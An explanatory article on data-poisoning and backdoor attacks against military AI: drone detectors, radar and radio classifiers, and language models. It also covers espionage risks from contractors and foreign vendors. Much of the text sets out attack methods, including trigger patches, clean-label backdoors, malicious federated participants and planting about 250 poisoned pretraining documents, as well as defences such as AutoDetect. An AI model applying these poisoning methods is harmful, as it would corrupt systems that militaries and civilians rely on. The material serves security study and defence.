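# Data and algorithm manipulation attacks on military AI, and the espionage risks of relying on foreign engineers and vendors

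## Military AI systems and the people who build and maintain them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in video, plan strikes and draft paperwork. The behaviour of this software comes mostly from data and only partly from rules that programmers wrote, so an adversary who can change the data can change the behaviour. Manipulation attacks can target that data, the documents a system reads while in use, or the model and its code. The same access also allows espionage, because someone who helps build or run a system can copy what it holds. A military's exposure to both risks depends heavily on who can reach its systems. These people range from the crews who record drone footage to the engineers who keep the servers running, and many of them work for private companies, some of them foreign.

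### Three kinds of system

Image-recognition software draws a box around each object it detects in a frame of camera footage and assigns it a class such as "person" or "vehicle". The algorithms in the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven programme detect, track and classify objects and identify patterns (NGA, 2024). Militaries want such tools because they collect far more imagery than people can watch. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*, Ukraine runs a detector over more than 100,000 drone video streams a month, and it finds about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

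A decision-support system combines data from many sources and proposes assessments, targets or actions to commanders. The best-known is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, and Palantir, a data-analytics company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, contains the Maxar estimate and much of the public detail about Maven. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. On the operator's screen, a yellow box marks a possible target in a live satellite or drone feed. The operator can select it, compare the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the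 strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

US officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with roughly 20 people, the output of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS argues that analysts lose no rigour because they still review and validate the machine's labels. But if 20 people do the work of 2,000, each has far less time to notice that an item is wrong.

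General-purpose language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to requests. The Pentagon offers several through its website GenAI.mil. The site opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department later added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Staff use ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Gemini is cleared for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Fortune (2026) reported that the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, and by late September an official counted more than 2 million in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

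In practice, military systems combine different kinds of AI. Language models inside Maven can analyze thousands of detections from image models for patterns over time, so an image model's error can end up in a written assessment. Anthropic's Claude was the first language model on the classified networks. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026, Undersecretary Emil Michael conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch.

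### One detector, from footage to update

A detector that runs on a drone and marks vehicles on the ground, for example, is essentially a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with an image. Training sets the weights from examples, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like. A computer runs the formula on an example, compares the answer with the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this across the whole set of examples.

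Building a military AI system starts with collecting data, and footage of enemy armour is hard to get in peacetime. Ukraine has become a major source. In March 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered millions of drone videos to Ukrainian companies and allied nations (Steckler and Winter-Levy, *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, 2026). The American startup Enabled Intelligence also offers half a million hours of Ukrainian combat video, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026). To use the ministry's platform, Avengers Labs, foreign firms must show that they have no ties to Russia, do no business there, are not under sanctions and do not operate in occupied territory. Those checks protect the footage from leaking, but they don't assure buyers that nobody altered the frames before they arrived.

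Labellers then mark what each frame contains, and these labels serve as the correct answers in training. In October 2017 Google sent satellite images for Project Maven to CrowdFlower, later Figure Eight, a company that splits tasks among freelancers online. A company representative told The Intercept (2019) that the freelancers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia, Russia and the United States. The Intercept did not show that people in the three countries outside the United States handled Maven images, and it reported no deliberate mislabelling. Workers who do not know the purpose of a task would also struggle to sabotage it usefully. NGA has since sought a single labelling contractor, for up to $708 million over up to seven years. Breaking Defense reported that Enabled Intelligence won the contract, so the firm that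 sells Ukrainian footage also labels images for Maven.

Few militaries have enough labelled images to train a detector from scratch. Their engineers usually start with a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large general collection, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised set. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested how well public material alone would work. The team came from eight companies and institutes in six European countries, including Rheinmetall, Hensoldt, Kongsberg and the Dutch research organisation TNO. They used eight families of public detectors, nearly all pre-trained on MS COCO, a collection of 328,000 images of everyday objects. One family had instead been trained partly on 3.3 million captioned pictures that a pipeline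 had collected from the web. The people who posted the pictures and wrote the captions did not know their work would be used in a weapons study.

The team fine-tuned the models on VisDrone, a set of some 10,000 civilian drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the images, but the Europeans did not collect or label them, and fine-tuning adjusted the models' weights to fit them.

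The team tested the detectors on a closed set of 3,316 frames that the public models could not have seen, taken at a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The vehicles included T-72 tanks and other armour. Each detector was scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Fine-tuning raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on ground images from 26.9 to 18.9. On small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. The aerial images all came from France and the ground images all from Norway, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location. The team's conclusion that training on military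 images is still crucial nevertheless seems safe. It also means that downloading a public model does not remove the problem of trust, because a military still needs footage, either its own or someone else's.

A good score on a closed test set shows that a detector works on images like those in the set, but it does not rule out deliberate tampering. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) explains that a well-designed attack leaves accuracy on clean test data high, so the model passes its evaluation and goes into service. Such an attack can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, called the trigger, is present. If the testers' images do not contain the trigger, the test cannot reveal the backdoor.

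During deployment, software engineers install the weights and the code that runs them on the drone or on servers that receive its video. Contractors often stay on to operate the system. A US Marine Corps message, for example, describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated, with data that belongs to the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. If the software runs in a commercial cloud, the provider's engineers maintain the servers, sometimes through a digital escort, a worker with a security clearance who enters commands for an engineer who is not allowed access. NATO bought its own Maven in 2025, so allied staff are involved too.

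The work continues after a model is trained, because real-world conditions drift away from the training data. Guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies treats this "data drift" as a major risk, alongside poisoned data and the data supply chain. Retraining is the remedy, and militaries want to do it quickly. In Project AMMO, the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit cut the time to update target-recognition models on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Five software companies supplied the tools, while developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked on the models, according to ExecutiveBiz. The project received a further $16.5 million in 2025 and now extends beyond mine-hunting,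 Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported. The operational case for speed is strong, but every update repeats data collection, labelling and training, and doing this in days instead of months leaves less time to inspect the data.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) includes training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services in the AI supply chain. Governments monitor parts of this chain. The US Navy SBIR software call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* requires bidders to name any foreign nationals they would employ, with their countries of origin and planned tasks, and warns that export-control law may restrict them. Such a rule covers the bidder's staff but not the people who created a public dataset on which the bidder's model may first have been trained.

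Developers build language models in much the same way, using text instead of images. They pre-train the models on enormous, only partly curated collections from the internet, fine-tune them on smaller sets of instructions and answers, and adjust them again using human ratings. Many models also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives both to the model. The US Army's chatbot for recruiters, Staff Sgt. Star, answers from a curated store of approved Army guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Anyone who can edit such a store can change the model's answers without altering its weights.

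### Wrong behaviour, leaked secrets and deceptive inputs

An attack on integrity makes a system do the wrong thing, as when a drone's detector misses a tank or classifies an ambulance as a military truck. An attack on confidentiality exposes secrets, such as the footage, the model's weights, or the list of vehicles the detector can recognise, and can leave the system working perfectly. Security agencies add availability, which means that the system stays fit for use. Hershkovitz classifies poisoning that aims only to make a model worse overall as an attack on availability.

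An outsider may extract secrets from an AI model by questioning it repeatedly, without copying any files. A legitimate user's question can also produce a secret that nobody had written down. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described in MeriTalk a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, with proper controls on each. If someone asks it which units will have readiness problems in the next 60 days, the answer is an assessment of weakness that no single document contained.

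Integrity attacks differ in when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or changes training data before or during training, so the model learns the wrong weights and every copy of it has the fault. Evasion happens when the model is in use, and the model itself may be sound. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that even changes at the level of single pixels can have a significant effect. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that makes tanks hard for a detector to recognise needs only to get the pattern in front of the camera, without changing the detector. A backdoor may also respond to a mark on a vehicle, so it can look identical to a pilot, but the mark works only because someone interfered with the model earlier.

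The distinction matters for repair because restoring an earlier, clean set of weights can remove a backdoor but will do nothing against a deceptive pattern that also fooled the earlier version. Tampering with retrieved documents fits neither description, since it happens during use but requires access to the military's sources. Hershkovitz calls that poisoning too. Reserving the word for training data is more useful to defenders, because they can fix a corrupted document store by cleaning it, while corrupted training data also affects the model's weights.

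### Access

Attackers can carry out evasion from outside a system, but most other attacks require some access to the system or its inputs. Most espionage also requires access, and often the same access serves both purposes. A labeller who can mark a tank as a lorry can also see which vehicles interest the customer. An engineer who can replace a model's weights file can usually copy it. An allied officer who may upload documents to a shared system can read others there. When a state relies on outsiders for this work, it must give them that access, and a foreign intelligence service that recruits or pressures one of them gains it too.

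Reliance on foreigners is only part of the problem. Hershkovitz counts insiders among the plausible attackers, and a military's own staff can betray it. An attack through public data requires no recruit, since the attacker may only have to place corrupted material where a future system is likely to ingest it. Here too, the military exposes itself by choosing to use that data.

Germany's cyber commander ruled out buying Maven in April 2026, calling it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to the national military database, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report on Reuters' coverage. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, replied to such concerns that customers decide whether company staff take part, that any who did would need local citizenship and clearance, and that Maven can run without them. Poland is buying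 Maven on terms that keep the data under the full control of its armed forces, Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence* reported. These assurances mostly concern confidentiality. A customer can control its data without controlling who writes the code or prepares the next update, and an attack on integrity could come through either.

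## How poisoned training data changes a model

A military can vet everyone who writes its code and still field a corrupted detector, because an attacker can poison the images used to train it. The attacker does not need access to the training computer. The defender's own engineers run the training, which fits the model to the poisoned examples in the same way as to the clean ones.

### The clean part and the poisoned part

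Training searches for the weights that minimize the total loss, which is the sum of the model's errors on all examples. Image classifiers commonly measure the loss on each example with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labelled answer. If an image is labelled "tank" and the model gives that label a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.05. At 1%, the loss is 4.6, so confident mistakes add much more to the total.

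Now suppose an attacker stamps a small white square on some pictures of tanks and relabels them as trucks. If these pictures make up a share *r* of the training set, the average loss has two parts:

average loss = (1 − *r*) × (average loss on clean examples) + *r* × (average loss on poisoned examples)

Training minimises the sum of the clean and poisoned losses, and nothing in the data marks which examples are poisoned. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same objective for a model that recognises vehicles in radar images. It multiplies the poisoned loss by a factor, λ, that controls how strongly the attacker's goal counts, and adds the result to the clean loss. When someone only mixes poisoned examples into a training set, λ equals *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the poisoned fraction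 of the data, so λ is about 0.11 if a tenth of the data is poisoned.

A small share of poisoned data can account for most of the training loss. A model might give clean images the right label with 95% probability but ignore the white square, so that it gives the attacker's label only 1% probability on the stamped images. If a tenth of the data is poisoned, the clean images contribute about 0.05 to the average loss and the stamped images about 0.46. Even if only 1% is poisoned, the stamped images account for nearly half of the loss. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to fit them.

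The model can fit the poisoned images by learning that a white square means "truck". This rule doesn't raise the loss on clean images, which have no square, so the loss can be small on both clean and poisoned images. The model could instead shift its answers towards "truck" for every tank, but that would raise the loss on clean images. If the model can reliably detect the square, it minimizes the total loss by classifying ordinary tanks correctly and calling any tank with a square a truck. Such a model has a backdoor, and the square is its trigger.

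An ordinary test measures only how the model handles clean inputs, so it misses the backdoor. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports experiments with 10% of the training data poisoned. The choice of trigger pattern strongly affected the attack's success rate, which exceeded 60% for several combinations of model and pattern, but it barely changed the trained model's accuracy. Accuracy on poisoned validation data was also close to accuracy on clean data. This should worry developers who test on part of the same collection they train on, because if that collection is poisoned, the attacker chose some of the labels the test treats as correct.

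### What attackers aim for

Some attackers add mislabelled or corrupted examples just to raise a model's errors across many inputs. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, Strom (2021) tested how much damage one bad example could do. The test used simulated data and linear discriminant analysis, an old and simple method that separates two groups of points with a straight line. One poisoned point cut the classifier's accuracy to an average of 77.5% of its original level. But the attacker had to change that point, on average, about 165 times as much as an evasion attack would have changed an input to fool the unpoisoned classifier. Such an extreme outlier would be easy to spot. Modern image models also have far more data and weights, so the experiment mainly illustrates how an outlier can shift the boundary between groups.

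Other attackers want the model to make a particular mistake. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) distinguishes targeted poisoning, which makes the model wrong on chosen inputs, from backdoor poisoning, which makes it wrong on any input that carries a trigger, such as a mark on a vehicle. In both cases the model handles everything else correctly. A targeted attack might hide one ship whose pictures the attacker already has. A backdoor is more useful in war because the attacker can wait until the model is in service to choose which vehicles carry the mark. A backdoor attack also requires almost no knowledge of the model.

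Attackers who do know the model can design the poison more precisely. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe this as a two-level problem. At the inner level, the defender trains on a mix of clean and poisoned data and obtains the weights that minimise the training loss. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples so that those weights also serve the attacker's aim, subject to a limit on how much each example may change. Each change to the poison alters the trained weights, so an exact solution would require repeated retraining, and researchers use approximations instead. An attacker without access to the real model can design the poison using a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

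Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In the white-square example the attacker did, and anyone who looked at the pictures would see tanks labelled as trucks. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) describes a clean-label backdoor in which the attacker takes pictures that already belong to the target class, adds the trigger to some of them, and passes them to a victim who combines them with data from other sources. If the target class is trucks, the pictures show real trucks, correctly labelled, and some carry a faint pattern. The model learns to associate the pattern with trucks, and may later classify a tank with the pattern as a truck.

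Planting a backdoor with correctly labelled images is harder, because a picture of a truck already contains good evidence that it is a truck and the model depends less on the attacker's pattern. But checking the labels will not reveal the attack. Official lists classify poisoning attacks by both aim and label. The American standards body NIST has separate entries for data poisoning, clean-label poisoning, targeted poisoning, backdoor poisoning and clean-label backdoors. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, groups all five under data poisoning because attackers use the same basic technique.

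### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has changed or added. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If an attacker alters 50 of the 1,000 images in a training set, the poisoning rate is 5%. If testers then stamp the trigger on 200 new pictures of tanks and the trained model calls 150 of them trucks, as the attacker wanted, the attack success rate is 75%.

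Measuring the trigger's effect also requires the model's error rate on the same tanks without the trigger. If the model calls 10 of the 200 tanks trucks when they carry no trigger, it would have misread 5% of them anyway, and the trigger accounts for about 70 of the 75 percentage points. If it calls 140 of them trucks without the trigger, the trigger accounts for only about 5 points, and most of the errors occur because the model is bad at telling tanks from trucks.

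*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how researchers usually test the effect of poisoned data. They train a model on clean data, then retrain it with 5%, 10% and 20% of the data poisoned. To poison a picture, they add a white square of three by three pixels to the bottom-right corner and give the picture one fixed target label. They test each model on the untouched test set and on a copy with the square added to pictures from every class except the target.

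The poisoning rate depends on whether the researcher divides by the size of the whole dataset or of one class. In a dataset with ten equally large classes, an attacker who alters 10% of one class has altered only 1% of the dataset. Papers on clean-label attacks often give the share of the class, which is a much larger number.

### The TNO experiment on military vehicles

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A military detector must also find each object and draw a box around it, so an attacker can aim for more kinds of error: wrong labels, misplaced boxes, many false detections or no detection at all. The most direct test on military vehicles comes from TNO, one of the institutes behind the European comparison of public detectors. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called MilCivVeh from public online sources.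 Its 1,456 images contain 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

The team adapted an earlier attack called BadDet. They placed a colourful square patch in the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They made the patch slightly transparent, blending 80% patch with 20% original picture in each pixel, to imitate changes in lighting and to make the patch less obvious. The images measured 320 by 320 pixels and the patches between 10 and 50 pixels on each side. The team then fine-tuned pre-trained versions of two widely used detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the poisoned dataset.

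The team measured ordinary performance by the F1 score on clean test images. This score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real objects it finds, and 100 is perfect. They measured attack success on a copy of the test set in which every image carried the patch. The ranges below cover the nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
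|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | not applicable |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | not applicable |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attack never succeeded on more than a tenth of the images. The highest success rate, 52.2%, came from YOLOv3 at a poisoning rate of 40% with the largest patch, but the model's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that a developer would notice when testing it on correctly labelled images. The original BadDet experiments did better at a poisoning rate of 30%, with success rates of 48.5% on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday pictures, and 75.7% on the smaller VOC2007.

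Even the 52.2% may overstate the patch's effect. The poisoned models also labelled many clean images as military trucks, often at about the same rate as patched images and sometimes at a higher rate. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels in the training data seem to have caused the errors more than the patch did.

The poisoned objective shows how that could happen. Suppose the attacker relabels 40% of the tank pictures as trucks, and the model fails to connect the change with the patch. The labels then simply contradict each other, and the model minimises cross-entropy by giving any tank a 60% probability of being a tank and a 40% probability of being a truck. That leaves only a small margin, so a slightly unusual tank will be classified as a truck with or without a patch. Training on the same wrong labels without the patch would have separated the effect of the labels from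 that of the patch. The study did not include this experiment, so the patch's own contribution remains uncertain.

Patch size made no consistent difference either. In YOLOv10 at a rate of 30%, the smallest patch succeeded 39.4% of the time, and no other size exceeded 24%. The team infers that an attacker would need trial and error to find settings that work, and would probably have no chance to do this unnoticed.

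### How AutoDetect looks for patches

The same study presents AutoDetect, a tool for finding patched images before anyone trains on them. It needs only the data, regardless of which detector the developer plans to use. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly.

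The team trained the autoencoder on MS COCO, then ran it on a small set of images known to be clean, which for the military collection meant 99 pictures. For each pixel they computed the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. They moved a 25-by-25-pixel window across each picture one pixel at a time and averaged the error in each square it covered, which they call a slice. They then fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the slice errors of the clean pictures.

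To check a new image, AutoDetect computes all its slice errors and flags the image if the largest one exceeds a set percentile of the bell curve. The user sets this threshold, and the team suggests the 95th percentile or higher. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more patches.

The team scored AutoDetect by AUROC, the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the military images, AutoDetect scored 0.941. PAD, a method for locating and removing patches, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, which comes from factory inspection, scored 0.538. AutoDetect's lead over PAD was much wider on MS COCO, at 0.965 to 0.633. AutoDetect also ran far faster than PAD, which the team could test only on samples of the larger collections.

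These scores come from favourable conditions. The patch measured 25 pixels on each side, exactly the size of the slice, and half of the test images were poisoned. The poisoned share might be much smaller in real data. If 100 of 10,000 images carried a patch and the threshold flagged 5% of the clean ones, a reviewer would have to check 495 false alarms and at most 100 poisoned images. That is still less work than inspecting all 10,000.

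AutoDetect has a more serious weakness with small patches. With the standard slice, its score on MS COCO fell to 0.802 for 20-pixel patches and 0.527 for 15-pixel patches, which is close to guessing. The team doubts that such small patches could poison a model well enough to matter, but in its own attack experiments at a rate of 30%, the most successful patch was 10 pixels on YOLOv10 and 15 pixels on YOLOv3. Wrong labels may explain much of that success, so the results do not prove that small patches work, but they give no reason to dismiss them. The team did not test whether removing the flagged images repairs the model, and it expects AutoDetect to do poorly against poison that does not use a patch.

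### Radar images and radio signals

In experiments with other military sensors, attacks succeeded much more often even though a smaller share of the training data was poisoned. One such sensor is synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes and works at night and through cloud. Hou and colleagues used 2,814 training images of ten vehicle types, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, from MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of radar images. They studied federated learning, in which several participants train on their own images and send only changes in the model's weights to a central server, which averages them. Allies that do not want to share raw imagery might find this attractive.

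In the experiment, ten participants trained a model together, some of them malicious. The malicious participants blended a trigger, a bright spot of three by three pixels, into some of their images so that it was hard to see, and relabelled those images. Radar images make this easier because they contain speckle, a grainy variation in brightness that can mask the trigger. With plain averaging and one malicious participant, the attack succeeded on 85.2% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images was 92.8%. With three malicious participants, success rose to 98.6% and clean accuracy fell to 83.5%. Models in unattacked runs scored about 95%, so the attack with three malicious participants was much easier to notice in ordinary tests.

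Each malicious participant in these experiments poisoned at most half of its own images. If all ten participants had held equal amounts of data, one attacker would have poisoned at most 5% of the total. The shares were uneven, so this figure is rough, but it is far below the 20% that had almost no effect in the TNO study. But a malicious participant in federated learning controls its whole local training process and takes part repeatedly, so it has more power than someone who only adds poisoned images to a dataset. The team's defence cut the attack's success rate to between 2.8% and 10.2% in the same tests with one to three attackers.

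Attackers can also make radar triggers harder to see. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, used an evolutionary search to find triggers that succeed often and change the image little. They accepted only triggers that kept the poisoned model's error close to that of a clean one, so that the poisoning would be harder to notice. They report better results than five earlier attacks in tests on MSTAR and a collection of ship images.

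*Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019), which had funding from the US Army Research Office, is an early demonstration of data poisoning on radio signals. The classifier identified a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. A receiver could use such a classifier to decide whether a signal comes from an authorised source. The researchers took samples of one modulation, shifted their phase slightly by rotating each data point by a fixed angle, and labelled them as another modulation. The attacker would later transmit with the same shift.

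In tests on a public dataset, averaged over 50 runs, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at every noise level tried when 100 samples, 10% of the total, were poisoned. Accuracy on clean signals stayed very close to normal even with 400 poisoned samples. The trigger is a small phase shift, which hardly anyone can see among thousands of noisy samples, unlike a sticker on a tank. Randomly rotating the training data to remove the trigger cut accuracy on clean signals from 80% to 52% at one typical noise level, too large a loss for a defence. Grouping the model's internal responses did separate clean from poisoned samples.

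In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) attacked models that recognize modulation types and individual transmitters, using both mislabeled and correctly labeled poisoned samples. They report an attack success rate above 99.2%, with accuracy on clean data falling by less than 0.6%. They assume that a developer pays an outside firm to train the model. Such a firm can influence the training process as well as the data, so these figures describe a stronger attacker than one who plants samples in a public dataset.

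Several differences could explain the gap between these results and TNO's. The radar and radio models only classify, while TNO's model also had to locate objects. TNO's dataset was small and limited in variety, and the patch sat in a corner, away from the vehicles. The patch's position cannot be the whole explanation, because the original BadDet attack used the same position with more success. No experiment has tested these factors separately on military data.

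In all of the radar and radio studies, the researchers added the trigger on a computer. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a simulated attack that uses reflectors placed around a vehicle to deceive a radar model, which is evasion rather than poisoning. According to the paper, nobody had physically demonstrated any attack on radar target recognition as of late 2025. TNO's patches were also digital, whereas a physical patch on a tank would look different depending on distance, angle, mud and light.

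Backdoor triggers have at least had some physical tests with cameras. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven ordinary objects as triggers for face recognition. The team had to photograph volunteers wearing the objects because it knew of no public dataset in which the same object appeared on many different people. An enemy that wants a physical trigger would have to do similar work with vehicles instead of faces.

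### Whether such poisoning rates are realistic

Mislabelling a fifth or more of a training set is a poor way to attack a model. Liezenga and colleagues raise this objection to their own attack, because someone who inspects the data could find so many wrong labels, and a test on correctly labelled images would reveal the damage. Strom also found practical difficulties, even on simulated data. An attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data did considerably worse than one who had the exact data, and small approximations in the calculations spoiled the result.

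Militaries reuse public data and pre-trained models. TNO's researchers consider it extremely time-consuming, and sometimes impossible, to build military detectors without them, and they assume that nobody fully inspects large public datasets by hand. Strom gives the example of a French proposal to train a recogniser on open-source images of military vehicles. An adversary could post correctly labelled but subtly altered pictures online for the project to collect. Radio researchers rely on a few shared public datasets, so one altered dataset could affect many systems. A poisoned pre-trained model can also pass its fault to models built from it. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu cite earlier work in which this happened with a model trained on poisoned images.

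This reply shows how an attacker could get poisoned data into a system, but not how they could get enough of it in. That is much easier with a small dataset. Poisoning 20% of MS COCO's 328,000 images would require control of 65,600 of them, while the same share of MilCivVeh is 291 images. Footage of enemy armour is scarce, so a military's specialised dataset may be small and come from a handful of suppliers, and one dishonest supplier could provide a fifth of it without doing anything unusual. A reviewer could still find the wrong labels, but a buyer who cannot get other footage has a reason not to check closely.

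The required poisoning rate may also fall. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) tested rates from 1% to 10% on several image classifiers. Attack success rose with the rate while accuracy fell negligibly, and 1% was enough for high success on some datasets. On a traffic-sign dataset with many classes, a higher rate raised success by 9.64% and lowered accuracy by 0.40%. For language models, the share of poisoned data may not be the right measure, since as few as 250 poisoned documents have planted a backdoor.

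Object detectors have so far been harder to poison than classifiers. TNO's result is good evidence that the known patch attack works poorly on them at low poisoning rates, but weaker evidence about future attacks. Liezenga and colleagues expect a much greater risk than from the attack they tested if someone adapts clean-label methods to object detection, because the attacker would need fewer images and every label would be correct.

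## Poisoning of language models and of the sources they read

Nobody can read the hundreds of billions of words used to train a language model or vet every page a chatbot might look up, whereas a reviewer could check every picture in a small collection of tank images. False text can reach a language model during pre-training, during fine-tuning, or through retrieval while people are using it.

Developers pre-train language models mostly on copies of public web pages, so an attacker can poison pre-training just by placing text on pages that a developer will later copy. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that removing the effect may mean training again from scratch, so it can last as long as anyone uses the model or builds on it. To poison fine-tuning, an attacker must control some of the examples or ratings,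 which often come from outside contractors. The fault then stays in that version of the model and its copies. To exploit retrieval, an attacker needs only a document that the software will find. Removing the document returns the model to normal, but does not correct reports already written from it.

### Why the number of documents matters

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, following a common rule of about 20 tokens (word fragments)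 of text per weight. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began like an ordinary document, then contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size when the team used 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

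In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the tokens, the smallest model would take about 7,100 documents of the average length used in the experiment and the largest about 155,000, so bigger models would be safer. A developer cannot dilute such an attack by collecting more text, and a larger collection takes in more sites where an attacker could plant something. Defenders should therefore count the poisoned documents that get past a filter. A filter that removes 99% of them still lets 250 through if the attacker planted 25,000.

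Diluting poisoned examples with clean text may do so little because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so more of it gives the model little reason to respond to the trigger differently. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening effect of the extra clean text. In a smaller experiment, the team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the backdoor slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text only.

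The pre-training experiments tested only backdoors that made a model produce gibberish or switch language. A gibberish backdoor could still harm a military by making a tool that sorts incoming reports fail on every report containing the trigger, though its users would notice at once. A backdoor that subtly changed an assessment would be far more dangerous, and Souly and colleagues do not settle whether this would take more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Earlier work they cite found that gibberish backdoors did survive it, in models of up to 7 billion weights with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, and the leading commercial models are much larger.

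### Getting text into the training data

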